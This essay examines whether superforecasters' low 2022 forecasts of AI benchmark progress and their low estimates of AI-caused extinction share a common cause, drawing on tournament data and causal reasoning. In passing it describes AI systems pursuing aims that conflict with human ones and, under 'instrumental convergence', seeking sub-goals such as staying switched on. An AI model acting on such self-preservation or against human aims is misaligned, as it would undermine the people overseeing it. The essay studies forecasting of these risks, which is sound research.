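# Do low forecasts of AI progress and low estimates of AI extinction risk share a cause?

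## The missed AI forecasts and the low extinction estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to humanity, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people forecast and how to improve forecasts, ran the contest from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about two years. The other 89 were experts in fields relevant to the threats.

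By mid-2025, some of the tournament's questions had been resolved, and the superforecasters had done badly on those about AI. On average, they had given about a 10% chance to four results that AI systems later achieved. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the tournament's AI specialists gave 3%.

The forecasts of AI progress were too low. This implies that the extinction estimate is also too low only if the same cause lowered both. That cause could have been doubt that AI would keep improving, a general expectation that the world changes slowly, or distrust of long theoretical arguments. The forecasters may instead have had separate reasons for the two judgments, in which case their underestimate of AI progress on math problems is weak evidence about extinction risk.

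### Who took part, and what FRI paid them for

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with Karger, an economist and a research director at FRI, about how the tournament worked. The superforecasters came from earlier tournaments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helps to run FRI. They had earned the label on questions such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break out in some country, so their track record is real but limited to short-run geopolitics.

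The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited experts by writing to academic labs, companies and think tanks and asking its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements, according to passages of the tournament report that readers quoted beneath FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A "domain expert" is an expert answering questions in their own field, so on AI questions the term means the AI specialists.

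Neither group is a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out far more often (51% compared with 19%). Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the superforecasters who did join may have been a little more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also acknowledged that the most worried experts might have stayed away because they had more urgent things to do.

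The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. FRI then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, which had deadlines in 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more of them. At every stage FRI asked participants to explain their forecasts in writing, and their explanations came to more than five million words.

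FRI set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030 on the shorter-run questions, using a proper scoring rule. The best-known such rule gives a forecaster who reports probability *p* a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Forecasters also won cash prizes for persuasion if their teammates voted their comments and explanations the most helpful.

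Rewarding accuracy doesn't work for a question about 2100, because the promise of ten dollars at the end of the century won't change anyone's answer today. FRI therefore asked participants for their own estimates, without a reward, and also rewarded them for accurately guessing what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The extinction figures that people quote from the XPT are the unrewarded estimates.

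The superforecasters' monetary rewards depended on their AI benchmark forecasts but not directly on their own extinction estimates. That difference could matter. Karger described an earlier experiment in which he and his coauthors split 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them questions with checkable answers. The group without a reward did worse than both the group rewarded for accuracy and the group rewarded for guessing what superforecasters would say.

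Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion left both sides roughly where they had started. They find this easier to understand if people look for confirming evidence when they are less likely to face embarrassing feedback. If that is right, a forecaster's general outlook can shape an answer about 2100 more than one about 2024. But heavy dropout among experts makes it hard to measure how far views moved, and Karger called it a big problem for that purpose.

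### The AI results that the forecasters thought unlikely

A capability forecast is a probability or a date for what AI systems will be able to do. Four of the XPT's capability forecasts have drawn most of the attention. Three concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare AI systems. MATH has problems from math contests, and the system must supply its own answers. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. QuALITY tests reading comprehension through multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth forecast was for when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading math contest for high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

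The odds below come from *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of how the first batch of questions turned out.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
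| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts did better, giving each result between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. They still gave each of the four less than a 50% chance, and the IMO gold less than one chance in eleven. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. An explanation that applies only to superforecasters, such as ignorance of the technical literature, can therefore only partly explain why the forecasts were too low.

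Earlier forecasters had made the same mistake as the XPT's participants. *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 essay by a researcher who had commissioned forecasts on MATH and MMLU, reports that the first year's results landed in the far right tail of what those forecasters had thought possible. The researcher had underestimated progress too, as had the AI experts the researcher talked to. The first year's forecasts were checked against results around the middle of 2022, when the XPT was just starting.

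Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a forecast can be sound even if an event it rated unlikely occurs. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. They were not independent, because the same advances in language models (AI systems that read and write text) raised the scores on all three benchmarks, so anyone who underestimated those advances would miss several questions at once. If instead either all four results or none of them had been bound to occur, the chance of getting all four would be the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The true chance for each group lies between these extremes, and even 2.3% is low enough to cast doubt on the superforecasters' forecasts.

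Forecasts of AI training costs followed the same pattern. The median superforecaster predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million by 2024, and the median domain expert predicted about $65 million. In September 2024, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected both figures to prove too low, especially the superforecasters'.

FRI found that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions ranged well beyond AI and included climate technologies whose progress both groups overestimated. The superforecasters were not bad forecasters in general, so their underestimates of AI progress need a more specific explanation.

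AI has since moved well past all of these results. In 2025 the gold-level systems all failed the IMO's sixth problem, usually the hardest. *Hurtling through 2026* records that several AI systems earned a perfect score of 42 in July 2026. AI has also caught up in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a benchmark comparing AI and human forecasters. The 2022 questions are now useful as a record of what people expected.

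### The estimates for 2100

Forecasters in the XPT estimated the risk of two kinds of AI disaster. "Extinction" meant that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts. For catastrophe, they were about 2% and 12%.

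These numbers are low only by comparison. Both groups gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction than any other single threat in the tournament. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from all causes was 1%, and the experts' was 6%. An estimate of 0.38% is not a dismissal of AI risk, since plenty of policy exists to deal with smaller risks.

The second decimal place of these estimates is also unreliable. Karger stressed that researchers know very little about how well people forecast such low probabilities. When FRI surveyed the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, and giving different examples, lowered the typical extinction estimate by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee replying to readers of the announcement thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, which is plausible, but didn't estimate how much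 less. Even a small fraction of that effect would be large compared with the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

An extinction estimate is a different kind of judgment from a capability forecast. A forecast of whether a system will reach a certain score on MATH concerns one quantity with a recent history, and anyone can check the result a few years later. To estimate the chance of extinction, a forecaster must first judge how capable AI will become, then whether the systems will pursue aims that conflict with human ones, whether people will give them power anyway, whether governments or armies could stop them, and whether anything could reach the last few thousand people in remote places. A forecaster can be badly wrong about capability and right about the later questions, or the reverse.

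Superforecasters typically gave low estimates of extinction risk despite expecting advanced AI decades before 2100. The question defined advanced AI by a long list of abilities, and the superforecasters' median date for its arrival was 2060, compared with 2046 for the domain experts. So the typical superforecaster cannot have reached 0.38% just by assuming that advanced AI, as that question defined it, would not arrive this century.

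Forecasters can approach either kind of question in two broad ways. Those who take the inside view reason from the mechanism of the particular case. In 2022 that meant asking what made language models better at math and whether it would keep working, or tracing how an AI system might threaten humanity. Those who take the outside view ask how similar cases turned out. Enthusiasts had promised human-level AI before and been wrong, and predictions of the end of the world have a poor record.

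A person who habitually trusts the outside view could well end up with a low number on both questions. But the outside view does not always lead to a low number, because the result depends heavily on which similar cases the forecaster picks. If a benchmark's own past scores have been climbing quickly, for example, comparing against them leads to a forecast of more rapid gains.

### Why the cause matters

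If a single disposition lowered both judgments, the results of 2025 exposed a fault that also affected the 0.38% estimate. Anyone who relies on that figure should then raise it, by an amount that depends on how much the fault lowered it. But if the superforecasters gave a low number mainly because they thought it nearly impossible to kill everyone on Earth, an AI system's gold medal in mathematics is almost no evidence against that belief. The medal would still justify a much smaller increase, because faster progress means powerful systems will exist for more of the years before 2100.

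Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which extinction estimates were more accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the tournament began, that accuracy feedback in this field is slow. For extinction it is also very weak. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity died out, and survival would barely distinguish them. Someone who put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38% gave a 99.62% probability to avoiding it, and someone who said 3% gave 97%. Eight decades without an AI extinction would therefore favor the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03 (99.62 divided by 97).

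The remaining evidence is indirect, and the missed AI forecasts are the most obvious piece of it, although FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. If the argument from a common cause works, it also applies to the domain experts. They underestimated AI progress too, though by less than the superforecasters, and whatever lowered their capability forecasts may also have lowered their 3% estimate of extinction risk.

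## Stating the rival explanations so that they predict different things

At least five causal explanations fit the superforecasters' low estimates of both AI progress and extinction risk from AI. To tell them apart, we need other answers from the same people, including their estimates for threats such as nuclear war and how they revised their forecasts after AI surprised them.

### Five ways to get two low numbers

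One explanation is a chain, in which a low forecast of AI progress itself lowers the estimate of extinction risk. Someone who doubts that AI will be able to do a scientist's job this century will also doubt that it will wipe out humanity this century, because a weak system would be unlikely to manage it. The essay *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* offers this as a possible explanation of the XPT's low figures. The superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, meaning that the economy would grow by at least 15% in a single year.

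How much could a chain explain? If only powerful AI could kill everyone, then

P(extinction from AI) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(extinction | powerful AI arrives),

where the upright bar means "given that". The last term is the conditional risk, and in a pure chain the capability forecast affects only the chance of arrival. Someone who shared the superforecasters' median date of 2060 for advanced AI gave at least a 50% chance of arrival by 2100. If that person also put extinction at 0.38%, their conditional risk was at most 0.76%, and even certainty that advanced AI was coming would no more than double their estimate.

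The answer changes if only AI strong enough to bring 15% growth could kill everyone. A forecaster who gave such AI a 3.75% chance of arriving and put extinction at 0.38% would have a conditional risk of about 10%. If they became certain that such AI would arrive and kept the same conditional risk, their extinction estimate would rise to about 10%. Counting the years between 2070 and 2100 would raise the chance of arrival and lower the conditional risk. Whether a chain can explain the low extinction estimates therefore depends heavily on what "powerful" means.

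With a common cause, one factor lowers both judgments and neither judgment affects the other. For example, a barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, a forecaster who assumes that things rarely change fast would predict lower benchmark scores for next year and a lower risk of extinction from AI, even without considering the two questions together.

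A measurement artifact would link people's answers without linking their beliefs. Suppose Ana writes 1% whenever she finds something very unlikely, while Ben writes 5%. Ana will give lower answers than Ben on all such questions, even if they agree about everything. In *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) studied answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. They found that each respondent's way of rounding probabilities stayed quite stable from one wave to the next between 2002 and 2014. About half the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale. These rounding habits make a habit of writing low probabilities plausible, but they don't demonstrate one. Such a habit also couldn't explain why the superforecasters gave lower dollar estimates than the domain experts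 for the cost of training runs.

Group membership can make unrelated beliefs go together. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) uses a simulation to show how. Each simulated person repeatedly chooses between two actions. Everyone knows that the first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds slightly more often, but people aren't sure whether it is better or worse than the first. Each person starts with a random level of confidence that the second is better and takes whichever action looks better. They then learn from their own and one another's results by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. If they all trust one another's results equally, they always end up agreeing, though sometimes on the wrong answer.

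Weatherall and O'Connor then gave everyone two or more unrelated problems of this kind and made people discount evidence from those whose beliefs differed from their own. The population split into factions. You could now predict a person's view on one problem from their view on another, although nobody in the simulation had an ideology or a motive to believe anything false. The mistrust also generally made people's beliefs less accurate. Weatherall and O'Connor present this as one way factions could form, and they don't deny that common causes sometimes produce them.

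Superforecasters might give low forecasts of AI progress and low estimates of extinction risk because the people they trust do. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's 2023 follow-up to the XPT, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together a skeptical group of 11 people, nine of them superforecasters, and a concerned group of 11 people who thought the risk from AI was much higher. People in both groups expected to learn a lot about AI risk from whether their own peers changed their minds. That could be deference, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that surprising new evidence has turned up.

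Lastly, a forecaster may have unrelated reasons for the two low estimates. In 2022, someone might have expected slow AI progress because they thought language models were hopeless at long calculations, and a low risk of extinction because they thought no weapon could reach everyone on remote islands.

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for reasoning from correlations to causes in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out as follows. Take two events, A and B, that happen together more often than they would by chance:

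P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

According to the principle, either A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. If C is a common cause, then C makes A more likely, makes B more likely, and satisfies the condition

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

The same equation must hold when C is absent. Reichenbach called this C "screening off" A from B. Once someone knows whether C happened, learning about A gives them no more information about B. If the air pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely when the barometer is broken and its mercury hasn't moved as when the barometer works.

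Reichenbach's example was a traveling theater company whose two leading actors usually eat together. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if the food is bad and a 10% chance if it isn't, so each is ill on 17% of nights (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights. They are both ill on 7.3% of nights, and the food accounts for the whole excess. On bad-food nights the illnesses are independent, so both actors are ill 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

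With the same numbers, if both actors are ill on a particular night, there is an 88% chance that the food was bad, so they may still have fallen ill for separate reasons. A correlation over many nights is evidence that a shared cause exists, but it can't establish that the cause operated on any one night. The superforecasters' two low medians are like a single night with both actors ill. Applying Reichenbach's principle requires checking, across many forecasters, whether those who expected less AI progress also gave lower extinction estimates.

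### Why a chain can look like a common cause

In an invented example, half of 200 forecasters assume that the world changes slowly. Of that half, 80% forecast little AI progress and 80% give a low extinction estimate, and the two answers are independent of each other. In the other half, both figures are 20%.

| | Low on both | Low on AI progress only | Low on extinction only | Low on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
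| Assume slow change | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Don't assume it | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| All 200 forecasters | 68 | 32 | 32 | 68 |

Of the 100 forecasters who expect little progress, 68 also give a low extinction estimate, compared with 32 of the other 100. Half of all the forecasters give a low extinction estimate, so both numbers would be 50 if the answers were unrelated.

A different group of 200 forecasters might have no shared disposition. A hundred of them forecast little AI progress, and 68 of those conclude from this that extinction is unlikely. Of the other hundred, 32 reach the same conclusion for other reasons. These totals match the bottom row of the table exactly, so someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell which group they came from.

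Measuring the disposition helps tell the explanations apart. If it is a common cause of both answers, 80% of the slow-change half give a low extinction estimate whether they forecast little progress (64 of 80) or not (16 of 20). Once the disposition is known, the forecast doesn't help predict the extinction estimate. If the disposition instead lowers the extinction estimate only by lowering the capability forecast, a gap remains within the slow-change half, where 68% of those who forecast little progress give a low extinction estimate, against 32% of the rest.

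One kind of chain would still produce the same pattern of answers as a common cause. Perhaps people first came to think that AI was progressing slowly, concluded that the world changes slowly, and then lowered their extinction estimates. The slow-change assumption would again screen off one answer from the other, because it sits between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a chain in either direction through a middle factor implies the same pattern of dependence as a common cause, so further analysis of the same answers won't separate the two explanations. We could separate them by learning which belief came first, or by changing one belief and seeing whether the other changes.

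### When the principle fails

Two things that drift over time will correlate even if nothing connects them. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high water tend to be years with expensive bread. If expectations of AI progress and fears of extinction both rise over a few years, that alone doesn't show they share a cause. Comparing different people at one moment avoids this problem.

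The principle also requires A and B to be distinct. A dart that hits the bull's-eye has necessarily hit the board, so no earlier cause is needed to explain why the two go together. Similarly, if an AI would have to be powerful to kill everyone, a forecaster cannot consistently give extinction by AI a higher probability than the arrival of powerful AI. This limit would produce some correlation between the two estimates even among forecasters with no disposition in common. Estimates that must add up to a fixed total are also linked. A forecaster who first sets the total risk of extinction at 1% and then divides it among the threats can raise the estimate for AI only by lowering the estimate for another threat, such as pandemics.

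Crude measurement can hide screening off. A tendency to expect slow change surely comes in degrees. If a researcher only sorts people into "slow" and "not slow", the people within each half will still differ, and some correlation between their answers will remain. That leftover correlation would look like evidence for a chain. The same thing happens if there are two common causes and the researcher has measured one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* also warns that some common causes don't screen off their effects, and that some things that do screen them off aren't common causes. (The most famous disputed cases come from quantum mechanics and have no bearing on forecasters.)

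The opposite worry is that the principle is too easy to satisfy. Mathematicians have proved that any ordinary set of probabilities can be extended to a larger set in which every correlation has a common cause of Reichenbach's kind. So the claim that *some* disposition explains both of the superforecasters' low numbers can't be refuted until someone names the disposition and says what else it should affect.

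### Four candidate roots

**Scaling skepticism** is doubt that larger models, more data and more computation will keep producing large gains in ability. It is common among specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Surpassing those scientists is much harder than reaching a benchmark score, so a person can doubt that existing methods could do it and still forecast benchmarks well.

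In the chain explanation, scaling skepticism lowers the extinction estimate by making powerful AI seem less likely. The skeptic doubts only that powerful AI will exist, so the skeptic's estimate of the risk if it does exist should be about as high as anyone else's. The skeptic's estimates for nuclear war and pandemics should also be similar to other people's. After surprising AI progress, the skeptic should raise both the capability forecast and the extinction estimate, by an amount that depends on the starting point. Someone who moves from a 40% to an 80% chance of powerful AI by 2100 should double the extinction estimate, but someone already at 90% has little room to raise either number. If that person doesn't revise, it is only weak evidence against a chain.

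A **slow-change prior**, sometimes called a normalcy prior, is a starting assumption that the world usually changes gradually and that extreme outcomes are rare. It is the most natural candidate for a common cause because it applies directly to both a jump in AI test scores and human extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues saw something like it in their skeptical group.

A person with this prior should still give a fairly low risk after supposing that powerful AI has arrived, since they would expect people to adopt it slowly and governments to have time to react. Their estimate should rise a little, because a world with powerful AI has already changed a lot. The prior should also lower their estimates of catastrophes in general and the chance they give to rapid progress in other technologies. After a surprise in AI, they should revise their estimates cautiously, because one fast-moving field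 is limited evidence about how the world usually behaves.

A habit of writing small numbers would also produce low estimates on every subject. One way to distinguish this habit from a prior that change is slow is to ask people for the probability that little will change. People with the prior should give a high number, and people with the habit should give a low one.

**Distrust of multi-step arguments** is reluctance to rely on a theoretical case that needs several claims to hold at once. If extinction requires six steps, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the total probability is 1.6%. (People worried about AI sometimes apply the same multiplication to survival, which they think also requires many things to go right.) Supposing that powerful AI has arrived removes one step and raises the total only to 3.1%, so someone who reasons this way should still give a low estimate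 of the conditional risk. This distrust should also lower estimates for other mostly theoretical threats, such as an engineered pathogen unlike any that has spread before, but have less effect on estimates for threats with historical precedents. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest future research on whether it carries over to other debates.

Distrust of long arguments does not easily explain *both* low numbers. Forecasting a MATH score two years ahead doesn't take a six-step argument, since one can extend a line on a chart. The distrust would lower that forecast only in someone who regarded the trend itself as theory. Higher benchmark scores should change such a person's extinction estimate very little. An AI system that actually did something dangerous should change it more, because an observation would have replaced a step in the argument.

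**Unfamiliarity with AI** can mean not knowing how fast the technology has been improving, or not knowing the arguments that it is dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of the XPT's participants had never really encountered those arguments. Someone can know about one and not the other. In Field's survey, the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, but the most concerned were slightly less familiar than others with standard machine learning. Among the experts, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would share sub-goals such as staying switched on. The survey can't show that ignorance lowers concern, because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and people may read about safety because they are already worried.

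Ignorance of AI would lead to low estimates only if people who know little about a subject fall back on some cautious default, which could be the slow-change prior. If they lack only technical knowledge, their estimate of extinction risk given powerful AI should be as high as better-informed people's, but if they don't know the arguments about danger, it should stay low. Ignorance of AI implies nothing in particular about their forecasts on subjects they know well. Their estimates should change most after they study AI, and surprising news should have a similar effect by prompting them to learn more.

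### Telling mixtures apart

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A slow-change prior could lower the extinction estimate directly, and also lower the capability forecast, which would lower the extinction estimate further. People who trust one another could spread that prior among themselves. Field found that the experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Either a shared disposition or factions like Weatherall and O'Connor's could produce those clusters. If several explanations are true, the tests can only indicate how much each contributes. If supposing powerful AI raises a skeptic's estimate halfway to a worried person's, the chain from capability forecast to extinction estimate probably accounts for some of the original gap, and something else accounts for the rest.

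The easiest way to test whether group membership explains the correlation between forecasts of AI progress and estimates of extinction risk is to look within each group. If membership fully explains it, the correlation will appear across all forecasters but not among superforecasters alone. A disposition that varies from person to person should also produce a correlation within each group.

A person who has separate reasons for expecting slow AI progress and low extinction risk can easily seem to have a slow-change prior. For example, someone who thinks it is nearly impossible to kill everyone will give low extinction estimates for nuclear war and pandemics as well as for AI. But that belief shouldn't lower their estimate of the chance that a disaster kills 10% of humanity, whereas a slow-change prior should.

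The table gives the predictions of each explanation taken alone. Its last column marks the explanation that predicts most nearly the same results.

| Explanation | Risk given powerful AI | Subjects other than AI | Comparing one forecaster with another | Extinction estimate after surprising AI progress | Predicts nearly the same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, such as from scaling skepticism | As high as other people's | Ordinary estimates | The two judgments correlate, even among people with the same disposition | Rises, if powerful AI had seemed unlikely | Unfamiliarity with the technology |
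| Slow-change prior | Rises a little, stays fairly low | Low for catastrophes and for fast progress | Correlate, but not among people with the same prior | Rises slowly | Habit of writing small numbers |
| Distrust of multi-step arguments | Stays low | Low where the threat is mostly theoretical | Correlate weakly, if at all | Barely moves without a real dangerous event | Separate reasons |
| Unfamiliarity with AI | High or low, depending on what the person doesn't know | No general pattern | Correlate, but not among people with equal knowledge | Rises as people learn more | Chain, if the gap is technical |
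| Habit of writing small numbers | Low | Low for every probability, including good outcomes | Correlate for probabilities, but not for dates or dollars | Stays among the lowest | Slow-change prior |
| Group membership | Whatever the group thinks | Follows the group's view, high or low | Correlate overall, but not within a group | Moves when trusted peers move | Slow-change prior, if the group shares one |
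| Separate reasons | Stays low, if killing everyone seems too hard | Low for extinction, ordinary for lesser disasters | Don't correlate | Barely moves | Distrust of multi-step arguments |

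## Looking for a shared disposition in the forecasters' own reasons

XPT participants explained their forecasts of AI progress separately from their estimates of extinction risk. The simplest way to look for a shared cause is to compare these explanations and check whether the same premise supports the low numbers in both.

A premise contributes to a forecaster's estimate if the estimate would change without it. Suppose a forecaster predicts slow AI progress because people have promised human-level AI since the 1950s and it has never arrived. The forecaster repeats this point when explaining a low estimate of extinction risk, but also thinks that no weapon could reach everyone on remote islands. If the forecaster would give the same risk estimate without the point about past promises, that point explains only the forecast of slow progress.

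Forecasters' written reasons should differ depending on which explanation is right. If low forecasts of AI progress lead to low estimates of extinction risk, forecasters should argue that AI won't kill everyone because it won't be powerful enough. If a general expectation of slow change lowers both numbers, they should appeal to a general rule on both questions, such as "big changes take longer than people expect". If they have separate reasons for each number, their two explanations should have little in common.

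### What the XPT's teams wrote

Each XPT team summarized its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Scaling skepticism is easy to find in these summaries. Several teams noted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, might need a new scientific breakthrough. They cited experts who thought that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has limits that more data and computation can't overcome. In its summary, one team called current AI research a dead end for AGI.

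These arguments come from the teams' explanations of their estimates for catastrophe and extinction, so some forecasters did connect AI progress to these risks. One team argued that only AGI could cause a disaster on the scale of extinction, and that many experts doubt that scaling up existing methods will produce AGI. But a person could share those doubts and still have expected a near-perfect MATH score by 2025.

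The teams also made a broader argument from track records. They pointed out that AI had fallen behind predicted timelines before, that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold forecasts hadn't come true, and that AI experts had usually been far too optimistic. A forecaster who accepted this argument would lower almost any forecast about AI, including one for a benchmark score. Of all the premises in these summaries, this one is the most likely to have lowered both the forecasts of AI progress and the estimates of extinction risk.

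On the question about training costs, some forecasters gave reasons closer to a slow-change prior. Those who expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost less than $40 million argued that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. The experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' but fell after the discussions. Since both groups' final forecasts were probably too low, the discussions seem to have moved the experts in the wrong direction.

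Many of the reasons the teams gave for doubting extinction have nothing to do with the speed of AI progress. One team thought the most common objection was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in isolated tribes, and that neither population would be an obvious threat to an AI. Others expected militaries to fight back, or people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. One participant later recalled a teammate who believed humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world.

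The table sorts the main premises by what they imply for each kind of forecast.

| Premise in the teams' summaries | Does it lower a benchmark forecast for 2024 or 2025? | Does it lower an extinction estimate for 2100? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up current methods won't produce AGI | Only if the limits are already close | Yes, by making powerful AI less likely |
| Predictions about AI have usually been too optimistic | Yes | Yes |
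| Training costs have been steady for years | Yes, if higher scores need more expensive training | Very little |
| Killing all but 5,000 people is extremely hard | No | Yes |
| An AI would have no reason to kill everyone | No | Yes |
| People will regulate AI and keep it away from weapons | No | Yes |

Most of the premises that lower the extinction estimate therefore can't explain the missed benchmarks. This is weaker evidence that the two forecasts had separate reasons than it seems, because the summaries list arguments without recording how much each person relied on them. A team might list six arguments about remote islands and militaries when its members were persuaded mostly by the one about failed predictions. The summaries also don't link each person's reasons for a benchmark forecast to that person's reasons for an extinction estimate.

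Another problem is that forecasters' explanations are thin. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* discusses a 2022 set of AI risk forecasts from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. According to the essay, none of the superforecasters seemed to use an explicit model, or even data from Epoch, a research group that tracks how much computation goes into training AI systems. At least one XPT team did discuss a published trend in training computation. But when people forecast from general impressions, a background disposition can affect their numbers more, and it is less likely to appear in what they write.

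### A participant's account of the hype argument

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, thought AI was underhyped in 2022 and tried to persuade his teammates of this. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He said he was unprepared to argue with them because he had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten smart people could see it this way.

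McCluskey could easily understand their suspicion. Someone who followed AI through news headlines would have seen about 75 years of exaggeration, with human-level AI always about 30 years away. He thought the industry had since switched quickly from overstating its progress to understating it, which is unusual for an industry.

McCluskey's main success was with a teammate who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the teammate came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the teammate had other, similar doubts but never got around to describing them.

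At the end, the team still disagreed widely about whether AI would have a big impact this century. McCluskey guessed that about half of this disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become. If he is right, capability forecasts have an important effect on risk estimates, but something else explains the other half of the disagreement. This is one participant's guess about people he disagreed with, and "a big impact" covers much more than extinction. Still, he talked with them for months, and his account of their suspicions matches the track-record argument in the team summaries.

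If many forecasters were suspicious of hype, that could have lowered their benchmark forecasts directly and their extinction estimates by making powerful AI seem further away. But believing that powerful AI was further away couldn't by itself explain most of the low extinction estimates, because the median superforecaster still expected advanced AI by 2060.

### The 2023 study of skeptical and concerned forecasters

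FRI's follow-up study tested the reasons for low risk estimates much harder. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their existing views. All 11 skeptics had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and had stood out there for good explanations and for working well with others.

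For the concerned group, the researchers sought people they expected to put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also funded the study. "Existential catastrophe" includes extinction, but also a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. At the start of the study, the median forecast was 0.1% among the skeptics and 25% in the concerned group.

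The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, and other material on the dangers of AI. The two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. Neither group moved far toward the other, though the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the reading and discussions and the median concerned participant spent 31.

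Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about the disagreement. The fourth was that the groups' worldviews differed on matters well beyond AI, and they found a good deal of support for it. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would make the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. They thought the world is too complicated for the future to unfold as theories predict, and that people would react to dangerous AI before it was too late.

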